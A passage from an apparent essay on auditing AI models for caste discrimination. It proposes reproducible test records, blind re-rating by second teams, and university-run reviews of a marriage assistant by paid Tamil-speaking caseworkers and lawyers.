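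Evaluators can leave less room for such excuses by keeping records complete enough for someone else to repeat the tests. A second team can then rerun them and judge the replies without seeing the first team's verdicts, as in the blind comparison of an internal team with outside experts. The company also has to keep the tested version of the model available, or the second team will be testing a different one.

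Unlike in Gujarat, evaluators of AI have no legal limit to measure against. No law specifies how often an assistant may rank a Dalit candidate lower for being Dalit. Until one does, evaluators have to publish the standard they used along with the result.

A company can try most of this without waiting for a law. The marriage assistant's makers could give a fixed sum to a university. The university would draw reviewers at random from a list of Tamil-speaking caseworkers and lawyers, pay them the same whatever they find, and have other reviewers re-rate a fifth of the replies. The contract should let the university publish the results, redacting only personal data and working attack prompts. This would be weaker than the Gujarat system, because the company would still choose the university and could decline to repeat the exercise. But it would cost far less than an embedded team and would cover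 the harms in the table that the company's own staff are least able to judge.
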